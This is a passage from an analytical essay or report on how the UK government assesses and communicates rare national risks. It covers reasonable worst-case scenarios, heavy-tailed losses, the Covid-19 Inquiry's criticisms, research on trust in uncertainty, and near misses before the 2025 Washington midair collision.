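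The complaint is partly justified, but officials took the 2 per cent from 1918, the worst influenza pandemic on record, and did not invent it to suit the hospitals. The 60 per cent figure was also a poor guide to a pandemic, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill and so miss mild cases. The virus had also not spread easily from person to person, and a strain that did might be much less deadly.

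But such a strain could still have killed 5 or 10 per cent of its victims, and officials had no good reason to rule that out. If they set those rates aside because hospitals could not cope, they removed the scenarios ministers most needed to see. A pandemic too large for the health service would be a reason to consider other measures, such as border controls, isolation of the sick and faster vaccine production.

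Cost matters when government decides how much to prepare. Suppose a dose of an antiviral drug costs £10 and prevents £1,000 of harm if somebody needs it. Another dose is worth buying as long as there is more than a 1 per cent chance that somebody will need it, so government should buy enough to leave only a 1 per cent chance of running out. Suppose also that a spare hospital bed costs £1,000 to keep ready and prevents £5,000 of harm if a patient needs it. By the same reasoning, government should keep enough beds to leave a 20 per cent chance of running out, which means preparing beds for a milder pandemic than the one it buys drugs for.

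No single reasonable worst case can give the right answer for both measures. Planners need to know how likely each of several levels of severity is, so they can weigh the cost of each measure separately. They cannot do this if officials have already adjusted the scenario to what the health service can afford.

### How much lies beyond the cut-off?

Excluding the most extreme versions of a risk does little harm if they are only slightly worse than the reasonable worst case, but it matters much more when losses have a heavy tail.

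Suppose that the yearly chance of a hazard killing more than x people, for any x of at least 1,000, is

P(more than x deaths) = 0.01 × (1,000/x)^1.5

This is a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.5. In the formula for deep landings at Heathrow, it corresponds to a shape of about 0.67, a much heavier tail than the 0.2 in that example. It gives these chances:

| Deaths | Yearly chance of more |
|---|---|
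| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3.2 million |

Officials might choose 100,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case, since a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 was the minimum for the 2019 assessment. Among the disasters that exceed a cut-off c, the average number of deaths above it is c/(a − 1), where a is the exponent. Adding c itself gives the average size of those disasters:

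average loss beyond the cut-off = c × a/(a − 1)

With an exponent of 1.5, this average is three times the cut-off, or 300,000 deaths. A government that had prepared for exactly 100,000 deaths would face, on average, 200,000 more than it had planned for whenever a disaster exceeded the cut-off. About one in 32 of these disasters would kill more than a million people. The toll cannot exceed Britain's population, but allowing for that limit lowers the average only to about 290,000.

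Only one in 1,000 of the disasters this hazard causes is severe enough to pass the cut-off, but those disasters account for a tenth of its expected deaths. Someone who saw only the reasonable worst case would not know about these disasters.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the average loss beyond the cut-off is 1.5 times the cut-off, and with an exponent of 1.1 it is 11 times. If losses instead followed the thin-tailed exponential curve described earlier, and officials again excluded the worst one in 1,000 disasters, the average loss beyond the cut-off would be at most 14 per cent higher than the cut-off. Two hazards with the same reasonable worst case can therefore have very different average losses beyond it.

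For most national risks nobody knows the exponent, so officials cannot say exactly how much they have left out. Where a model exists, they could still publish the average loss beyond the cut-off, which actuaries call the tail value at risk. For other risks, they could describe at least one scenario worse than the reasonable worst case and estimate roughly how much less likely it is.

### What the impact score hides

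Officials lose more information when they reduce the scenario to one impact score. For the 2012 register they took the mean of five scores, so a low score for one kind of harm could offset a high score for another. Suppose one event scores 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else, giving a mean of 1.8, while another scores 2 on all five. The second event ranks higher, even though the first kills about 1,000 times as many people if each step stands for a factor of ten.

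This example is extreme, because a disaster that kills so many people will usually also disrupt society and damage the economy. But the 2019 method had a similar bias against harm concentrated in a few categories. Departments were warned that a scenario scoring 0 in several categories was unlikely to reach the minimum impact for inclusion.

The top of the scale causes a different problem because the highest grade has no upper limit. Two risks in that grade can differ in impact by a factor of at least 100, as Lord Rees raised with Beddington. If the likelihood band also spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same square of the matrix can differ in expected harm by a factor of 1,000.

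The cap can also put risks in the wrong order when someone adds their two scores to compare expected harm. On a longer scale, a risk with a likelihood of 1 that is 100 times as severe as a typical grade 5 event would have an impact of 7 and a total of 8. With the cap, its total is 6, so it ranks below a risk with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, which totals 7. Yet the first risk has ten times the expected harm of the second.

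Hilton, whose evidence to the Lords drew on interviews with 12 civil servants, argued that capped five-point scales and reasonable worst cases together understate high-impact risks. The cap is partly justified, since any grade 5 event would already need a national response. Emergency planners may therefore gain little from finer distinctions, but ministers deciding how much to spend on prevention would gain a great deal. Adding grades 6 and 7 would take almost no work if departments already had estimates of the harm.

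### The two disease scenarios before Covid-19

The most damaging criticism came from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which reported in 2024 on how well Britain had prepared for a pandemic. For years officials had assessed only two kinds of infectious disease emergency in people, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease. The Inquiry set out the figures from three assessments:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
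|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |

In the influenza figures for both 2016 and 2019, 2.5 per cent of people who fall ill die. The 2019 figures include 70,000 more deaths only because officials assumed that more people would fall ill.

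The influenza scenario in the 2019 assessment had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario, with no scenario in between. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, fell into this gap. The assessment had treated coronavirus diseases only as small outbreaks.

Officials left the government's response out of the influenza scenario because they thought the effect of countermeasures would be hard to predict, but in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Some of the enormous difference in deaths between the two scenarios therefore came from the kind of inconsistency that the reasonable worst case was supposed to prevent.

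The figure of 200 deaths also gave a misleading impression of how much scientists knew. An Italian flag diagram of the evidence should have been mostly white, the colour for uncertainty. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of experts that advised the Department of Health, had called such an outbreak likely but declined to estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The department based its scenario solely on data from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed hundreds of people worldwide before health authorities contained it. The Inquiry called this a significant error because it implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

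The Inquiry accepted that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk, and that experts throughout the Western world had said so. But it did not accept that Covid-19 was a black swan, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It called the omission of such a pandemic from the assessments a fundamental error by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

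Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to expect government to plan for everything, and that the system relied on identifying useful capabilities and adapting them quickly. She said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity".

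Her argument against writing several scenarios for every risk is fair, but it is much weaker for pandemic influenza, which officials had consistently described since 2005 as the most significant civil emergency risk. They could have written three or four pandemic scenarios and kept to one scenario each for most other risks.

It is less certain that an extra scenario would have changed the plans. Officials had expected up to 820,000 deaths from influenza but had given little thought to stopping its spread. Hancock blamed a failure of "doctrine", and the modeller John Edmunds attributed this to the influenza scenario's lack of countermeasures. Officials could have written a coronavirus scenario the same way. But they would have had to ask what to do if neither influenza drugs nor an influenza vaccine worked, and that question leads fairly directly to testing, contact tracing and isolation.

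A scenario without countermeasures also leaves out the harm that countermeasures do. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness noted that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures. It pointed out that lockdown partly caused a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. If ministers had seen such a figure beforehand, they might have spent more on measures that could shorten or avert a lockdown.

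### The Inquiry's third recommendation

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned a review of its methods, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. That September, the academy recommended that officials write a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised them not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, which is hard to judge with confidence.

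The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed on both points. Its third recommendation is that the UK government and the devolved administrations stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and develop an approach that:

- assesses a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and the range of each kind of risk
- considers how to prevent or reduce an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences
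- analyses how risks could combine to make an emergency worse
- assesses long-term risks and their interaction with short-term ones
- assesses the effect of each risk on vulnerable people
- takes account of what the country is able to do.

The Inquiry also wanted assessments that reflected the circumstances of each of the four nations.

The first item would help with the gap between 200 and 820,000 deaths, but it would not settle how to treat outcomes beyond the cut-off. A department could write five scenarios, all milder than the old reasonable worst case, and claim to have followed the recommendation. Elsewhere in its report, the Inquiry said that scenarios should run "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case", and the recommendation would have been stronger if it had included those words.

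The last item needs care for the same reason as the 2 per cent fatality rate. The Inquiry argued that assessors should count good testing and spare hospital capacity because they reduce the harm a pandemic would do. This is right, provided assessors also show the harm without those measures. Otherwise an optimistic department could lower its own risk score by overrating its plans, as the health department did when it assumed that contact tracing would contain a new disease.

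### The registers of 2025 and 2026

The government had begun to change its scenarios before the Inquiry reported. According to the Inquiry, officials included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases in the 2022 assessment, and no longer tied the pandemic scenario to influenza.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) has a chapter summarising individual risks. Each summary describes a reasonable worst case, usually with a short account of how events might differ from it. Readers learn more from this than from a point on a matrix. But variations are easy to ignore when they have no scores of their own. Under the 2019 method, departments had to list "key variations" for each risk, yet the Inquiry found that they had done very little planning for multiple scenarios.

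The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps essentially the same definition of the reasonable worst case. The main pandemic scenario is now "disease X", an unknown pathogen, which corrects the earlier excessive focus on influenza. Officials assume that half the population falls ill, and add that the share could be higher or lower. They do not say how much higher it could be, or how likely a higher share is.

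Officials have also changed how they score impact. According to the guide, they now base the score on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, which should stop mild effects from cancelling out a huge death toll. But an event that is catastrophic in one respect may now score the same as one that is catastrophic in all seven.

The top grade, 5, still has no upper limit. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the failure of water infrastructure to grade 5, which puts it in the same square of the matrix as a pandemic that makes half the country ill. Both may deserve the grade, but the matrix can't be used to decide which needs more money. The likelihood bands are narrower than in 2012, increasing fivefold at each step instead of tenfold, although the lowest now covers everything below 0.2 per cent.

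The register contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, and some subjects have more than one entry. For example, a national power outage has an entry in the top impact grade, with a companion entry in a lower one. This is close to Beddington's suggestion that officials expand single points into several scenarios. Officials have not done the same for disease X, where the range of possible tolls is at least as wide.

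The guide puts the chance of a disease X pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent. If pandemics of any severity occur three times a century, the five-year chance is about 14 per cent, in the middle of that band. If the figure refers to a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918, which happened once in the 20th century, the same calculation gives 4.9 per cent, in the next band down. The guide does not make clear which kind of pandemic the government's estimate covers.

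## How should rare risks be explained to ministers and the public?

The disease X estimate is hard to use partly because of how officials explained it. In its seventh recommendation, the Blackett panel asked government to work more closely with behavioural scientists and risk communication experts on what officials tell the public and how they brief one another.

According to the Government Office for Science, many people find it hard to judge the long-term consequences of a severe event, such as the geopolitical effects of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and pay more attention to milder, more likely risks. After a disaster, they often demand immediate action without considering its consequences. They react more strongly to several deaths in one event than to the same number of separate deaths. They also describe risk in different language from expert assessors, but officials were careful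 not to call this ignorance.

People may pay too little attention to a rare disaster before it happens and too much just afterwards. Sir Mark Walport told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that governments are generally much better at managing the last emergency than the next one. Floods took up much of his time when he became Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and he found it quite difficult to persuade people to invest in protection against droughts as well.

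Officials also admitted that for many severe risks they did not know what the public would expect in a crisis, or how much abnormal risk people would tolerate. They suggested surveys to find out. Their chapter on communication refers to many behavioural studies but cites none of them, and relies on two examples instead.

### Chernobyl and the M40 minibus

Officials used the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident to argue that fear of a hazard can do more damage than the hazard itself. They said media coverage amplified fears about radiation and contributed to a sense of hopelessness in Ukraine and neighbouring countries. They linked this hopelessness to high rates of alcoholism and smoking, which they said had harmed health far more than the radiation had.

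Their only source was a 2011 article in *Nature*. They hedged each step of the argument but not the conclusion. The fair comparison is between deaths from radiation and deaths from the extra smoking and drinking that the accident caused. Smoking and drinking as a whole very probably killed more people in the region than radiation, but they do almost everywhere.

Suppose radiation killed 4,000 people, and smoking and drinking killed 200,000 in the same places over the same years. If the accident caused 1 per cent of the smoking and drinking deaths, that would be 2,000 people, half as many as radiation killed. If it caused 10 per cent, that would be 20,000, five times as many. Officials did not estimate this share, and it would be hard to do so. Drinking was already such a problem that Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against it in 1985, and the collapse of the Soviet Union six years later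 gave people other reasons for despair.

The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Officials also blamed the media without mentioning that the Soviet authorities had kept the accident from the public for two days. People who learn that their government hid a danger have good reason to doubt its later reassurances.

The other example is a 1993 minibus crash on the M40 motorway that killed 13 people, 12 of them children, and led to calls for compulsory seat belts in minibuses and coaches. Officials contrasted the reaction with the 5,217 deaths on British roads in 1990, an average of 14.3 a day. The contrast still holds for the year of the crash, when road deaths had fallen to about 3,800, or roughly ten a day.

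The public's reaction may have been reasonable. The crash drew attention to a danger with a cheap remedy, whereas the other road deaths that week probably had many different causes. There are also practical reasons to give more weight to deaths in a single event. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one city may overwhelm its hospitals, unlike the same number of deaths spread across the country over a year.

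### The chance of going years without a disaster

Planners often describe a rare event by its return period, the average time between occurrences. People can take "1-in-100-year flood" to mean that floods come at regular intervals, or that a town flooded last year is safe for the next 99. Beddington told the Lords committee that he had found it more effective to ask, "What is the probability that you will go five years, or 10 years, without" such an event? He thought this was more or less one of the panel's recommendations, but it is not in the review. In Recommendation 5, the panel called only for probabilistic analysis.

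If an event has a constant yearly chance p, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the chance of going n years without it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance | At least one in 5 years | At least one in 20 years | None in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 64% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 96% |
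| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

In *Threats and opportunities*, a talk near the end of his term, Beddington (2013) used a 20-year period because the register covered only the next five years. He put the chance of another influenza pandemic in that time at about 65 per cent, based on six pandemics in 120 years, or an average of one every 20 years. If pandemics occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 20 years is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

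Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 95 per cent confidence, the average is between about 0.4 and 2.2 pandemics every 20 years, so the chance of at least one in that time could be from 31 to 89 per cent. The estimate also depends on the period used. The 3 per cent a year in Matt Hancock's briefing note, which was based on the 20th century alone, gives 46 per cent over 20 years. Beddington also noted on his slide that severity was highly variable, and his 65 per cent included pandemics as mild as swine flu. The chance of one as severe as that of 1918 is about 1 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over 20 years.

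Beddington put the chance of 20 years without an eruption in Iceland at less than 1 per cent. That is correct for the average on his slide, 25 eruptions a century. The lower rate implied by his 2010 figures gives about 2.4 per cent, but the higher rate may be more accurate, since some early eruptions probably went unrecorded. A minister who heard either figure before 2010 would have found it hard to leave volcanoes out of the NRA.

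His question is much less effective for the rarest risks. A minister who hears that there is an 82 per cent chance of avoiding a 1-in-100-year disaster for 20 years may feel reassured, and a 99.8 per cent chance of avoiding a 1-in-10,000-year disaster sounds safer still. For these risks it is better to ask about several at once. Beddington gave a 20 per cent chance over 20 years of a solar storm like the one in 1859, and a 4 per cent chance of an eruption like that of Laki in 1783, which released huge amounts of noxious gas. If these risks and the pandemic are unrelated, the chance of avoiding all three for 20 years is 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.96, or 27 per cent.

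The formula fails when the yearly chance changes. Solar storms roughly follow an 11-year cycle, so the chance over five years depends on where those years fall in the cycle. Climate change shifts the yearly chance over a much longer period. Beddington's slides cited a projection that the yearly chance of certain heat events would rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 by the end of the century. The chance of at least one such event in five years would then increase from 23 to 97 per cent.

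Lord Rees raised the same difficulty with cyber and biological threats, which he said were becoming more likely every year. If a threat's annual probability starts at 1 per cent and doubles every five years, the chance of at least one event in 20 years is 54 per cent, three times the figure in the table. The formula also fails when one event makes another more likely, as when a large earthquake sets off others nearby.

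### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials may leave out the range around a figure like 65 per cent because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Panel member David Spiegelhalter later helped test whether this fear is justified. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in all. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a number alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

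On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it was given alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the sentence reduced it by 0.21.

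The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain than those who saw "3.9%" alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

These results show that officials lose something when they replace a range with a general warning. They do not show that numbers are always better than words, because the sentence was also much vaguer than the range. In another of the experiments, a range reduced trust by about a third of a standard deviation when given without a central estimate, but had no significant effect when given with one. Adding only the word "estimated" did no harm, but readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

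A later study from the same Cambridge research centre, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), covered more countries and asked about the future. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10 to 34 per cent, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

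In a second experiment, 2,309 people in Britain read either the average number of daily deaths in the past week or a forecast of that average for the next week. The forecast was 591, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source for either week.

Other researchers have found similarly small effects. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no effect, and most of the 28 used fictitious situations. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations,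 while reporting disagreement among scientists lowered it by 0.12. Experts often disagree about rare risks, so an honest account of them may slightly reduce credibility.

Officials also need people to act on warnings, as well as trust them. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States in which people who read about the uncertainty in a study of glasses as protection against Covid-19 were less willing to wear them. Officials who want people to prepare for an unlikely disaster should expect the same response, which is sensible when the evidence is weak.

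None of these experiments tested a probability such as 1 in 10,000 with a range that spans a factor of 100. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers seem to notice the presence of a range more than its width, which is often the most important thing to know about a rare risk. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) describes a related tendency to discount probabilities when a scenario is emotive, as most scenarios in a national risk register are.

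### Numbers on the published matrix

The case for putting numbers on the register's matrix is stronger than the review allowed. Numbers would let readers check the government's record, which they cannot do with a matrix that has none. If 20 unrelated risks are in a band of 5 to 25 per cent, between one and five of them should occur, on average, over the period it covers. If ten occurred, officials would have good reason to think their ratings were too low. Officials feared that numbers would give a false sense of accuracy, but a band this wide does not imply great accuracy.

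Without percentages, words can also give opposite impressions of the same estimate. The percentages in the 2023 register followed a scale that British intelligence analysts use to match words with probabilities. That scale calls a chance of 5 to 25 per cent "highly unlikely", according to The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*. The UK government's 2026 guide labels the same band "High".

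The numbers also need a time period. The 2026 matrix shows the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years but the chance of malicious attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. Suppose a flood and a cyber attack are both in the 5 to 25 per cent band. If the yearly chance of the attack stays constant, its chance over five years is between 12 and 51 per cent. Much of that range falls in the next band up. Officials could keep the shorter period for planning and also print the five-year equivalent, so that readers can compare the two kinds of risk.

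Even a well-labelled matrix is hard to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. Labels that clearly showed the uneven steps between bands helped people understand the matrix. There was weaker evidence for making the cells larger as the risk increases.

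Sutherland and Protopopescu reported in a leaflet that the government used a matrix of that shape in the 2020 register, and that people using it answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. They presented this as a success, although more than a third of the answers were wrong. A short written comparison beside the matrix, such as "about ten times as likely as", would probably help.

### Questions from ministers and alarming figures

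The Government Office for Science wanted advisers to present risks so that senior decision-makers felt comfortable challenging experts. It recommended familiar vocabulary and exercises in which ministers and officials work through a scenario. Few ministers can check a model of a nuclear accident, but they can ask what period a probability covers, which events it counts, and what could make the estimate badly wrong.

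After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked Beddington whether to evacuate British citizens from Japan and move the embassy out of Tokyo. His emergency science group estimated how much radioactive material was in the reactors and how high an explosion could carry it, and the Met Office supplied a weather forecast for the area about every four hours. The group concluded that even in a reasonable worst case, too little radioactivity would reach Tokyo to justify leaving.

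The French government decided to evacuate its own staff on the day the group prepared this advice. Beddington told the Lords committee that ministers then gave him "a fair bit of quizzing". The group did not change its advice, which he still considered correct in 2020. He could answer ministers because they could ask about each part of the argument separately. If he had told them only that the risk was low, they would have had to choose between his word and the French government's.

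He then took questions in four sessions from people who phoned the embassy, helped by specialists in health, food safety and radiation. The embassy published translations of the answers so that Japanese people could read them too. The idea came from the ambassador, David Warren. Callers could ask about what worried them, which is the two-way communication that officials recommended in the review.

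Fukushima was easier to explain than most emergencies because its worst case was reassuring. When it is alarming, as with the worst case of 65,000 deaths that officials published for swine flu, ministers still have to release it, because people may need it to protect themselves and will trust the government less if it leaks. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a guide for European food safety authorities, when a risk is very low but public concern is high, publishing information builds trust but may cause an overreaction.

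The evidence favours stating uncertainty publicly. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a British trial in which people read an invented announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then received conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust and became less willing to be vaccinated. Early estimates in an epidemic nearly always change, so ministers who sound certain will probably have to contradict themselves within weeks.

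The Treasury guidance on worst cases, which the review endorsed, also told officials to admit what they do not know, give regular updates and tell people what to do. The experiments suggest that officials applying this guidance to an alarming figure should give the most likely outcome first, because a range without a central estimate loses more trust. They should then give the worst case and the chance of exceeding it, or explain why they cannot estimate that chance.

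Practical advice may also help when scientists disagree. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* cites a Canadian study about a fictional micro-organism in tap water. People trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. Officials should also print the date of the data beside the worst-case estimate, because estimates can become outdated before the public sees them, as they did with swine flu.

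## What can be done about a rare risk before it happens?

Five of the panel's recommendations concern what government can do about a rare risk before it happens. The panel wanted government to plan for linked and compounding risks (recommendation 11), watch for early signs (3), learn from near misses (6), check whether its precautions work (4), and divide its money sensibly between rare risks and others (2).

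### Linked and compounding risks

Analysts who study hazards one at a time can badly underestimate how often two disasters will happen together. The Government Office for Science gives the example of the Russian drought and Pakistani floods of 2010, which were both caused by a blocking pattern, an area of high pressure that stays over one region for weeks. An analyst with separate records of the two hazards might have multiplied their probabilities to find the chance of both, but this works only when the events are unrelated.

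Suppose a blocking pattern forms in one year in 20. In those years the drought and the flood each have a 40 per cent chance of happening, and in all other years each has a 1 per cent chance. The chance of both is 16 per cent in a blocking year, which means that, across all years, both strike in the same year about once in 124 years. An analyst who simply multiplied the overall chance of each disaster, just under 3 per cent a year, would expect both about once in 1,150 years and so underestimate the risk more than ninefold.

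Pinatubo's eruption and the storm that soaked its ash had no common cause, so multiplying their probabilities would have been reasonable. Adding up the damage from each would have been a mistake, since a roof that can bear dry ash or a storm alone may still collapse under wet ash. The coincidence was also less remarkable than it sounds. If storms strike an area twice a year on average and ash lies on the roofs for a month, the chance of a storm in that month is 15 per cent.

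Planners cannot check every combination. The 80 or so scenarios in the 2012 NRA made 3,160 possible pairs and more than 82,000 groups of three. Officials suggested that analysts narrow the search by starting with one cause and tracing everything it might set off, or by starting with one place, or one part of a system, and asking which hazards could strike it together.

Engineers have since tried something close to the second approach. The Royal Academy of Engineering described a study for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises government on long-term infrastructure. The study's modellers simulated the failure of each point in Britain's electricity and digital communications networks, one at a time and whatever the cause, and followed the effects into water, rail and road. They lacked data on which sites depended on which, so in most cases they assumed that a site relied on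 others nearby. A model built this way would leave out a waterworks' dependence on a distant data centre.

Such links matter because a network may survive the random loss of many parts but still fail if it loses one or two key nodes, as the Government Office for Science noted of communications networks. Officials admitted that nobody understood well when a small failure would cascade into a large one. Walport told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in 2020 that societies had arguably become less resilient as they became more efficient, because they relied on just-in-time supplies, the internet and electricity. Hilton thought Britain might be somewhat poorly prepared for linked and compounding risks, even though the national assessment flagged them.

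### Warning signs

Some hazards have warning signs, such as the small tremors near a volcano that instruments can detect and that can signal a coming major eruption. No known sign reliably predicts an earthquake, so a country at risk of earthquakes benefits more from strong buildings than from searching for warning signs. Where useful signs exist, officials wanted robust procedures for monitoring and acting on them.

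The review also cites the social scientists Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon, who argued that major disasters incubate over time and may show recognisable patterns beforehand. Hindsight makes this hard to test, because investigators usually find neglected maintenance and ignored complaints after a disaster, but might find just as many at an organisation that has not had one. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of organisation before a department could treat such patterns as a warning.

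Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 200, and a sign appears before 90 per cent of disasters but also in 5 per cent of years without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a disaster that year is only about 8 per cent, so about 11 in 12 alarms are false. The sign is still valuable, because a disaster is then about 17 times as likely as usual. Officials could put hospitals on alert at 8 per cent and reserve evacuation for stronger evidence.

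People who hear many false alarms may respond badly to a real one. On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites an estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance. Alerts were audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half-hour before the crash. The controller reacted to the last one within about six seconds, so the false alarms may have made little difference that night. Homendy's agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), nevertheless recommended alerts that show how serious each conflict is. Departments could grade their own warnings in the same way.

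### Why near misses can make people feel safer

The Washington collision followed years of near misses. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a group of local controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the airport. Their managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

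The FAA had plenty of data. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. If one in 100,000 of these encounters ended in a collision, one would happen about every 21 years. An automated system for spotting risky events produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy told reporters that the FAA "could have used" its data "any time", according to FlightGlobal.

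Other organisations knew less. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice when crews flew above the permitted height. The airline could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other, and many helicopter operators never learned that they had set off collision warnings in airliners.

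Psychology may explain part of this failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more care if they saw it as one that almost happened.

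The first group may be ignoring a lot of information, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an air route is dangerous. In any month, a dangerous route has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss and a safe route has a 1 per cent chance, while accidents are very rare on both. After one near miss, the manager should raise the estimate from 10 to 69 per cent. A manager who records only that the month passed without an accident will leave it at about 10 per cent.

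A near miss sometimes justifies feeling safer. If a collision warning sounds and the pilots turn away in time, the event is some evidence that the warning system works, although it also shows that the aircraft got too close. If the aircraft miss each other by luck, the event is no reason to feel safer. A near-miss review therefore has to establish what prevented the accident.

Reviews of near misses should work best in the airline industry. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, discusses Carl Macrae's study of how the industry learns from close calls. But Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, found that airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. In their American data from 1990 to 2007, airlines improved only after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses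 in which the danger was obvious. Madsen still believed that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Government departments have far less practice at this and will probably do worse.

Near misses are also harder to count for national risks than for aircraft, but they can be very informative. In July 2012, six months after the review appeared, an extremely powerful solar eruption missed the Earth. It came from a part of the Sun that had faced the Earth about a week earlier. An analyst who counted only the storms that struck the Earth would have left this eruption out. If roughly one such eruption in ten heads towards the Earth, a record of all of them gives about ten times as many events for estimating the danger.

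The panel asked departments to include near misses in their reviews and suggested using each one to judge how existing plans would have coped. It did not define a near miss or say who must respond to one. The Washington case suggests that both a definition and a designated responder are essential. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database, so that outsiders can watch the trend. These measures may not be enough, since the NTSB can only make recommendations. It judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB*, 2026), and the National Academies were still warning of safety risks at the airport in November 2026 (Ryan, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, 2026).

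### Exercises and reverse stress tests

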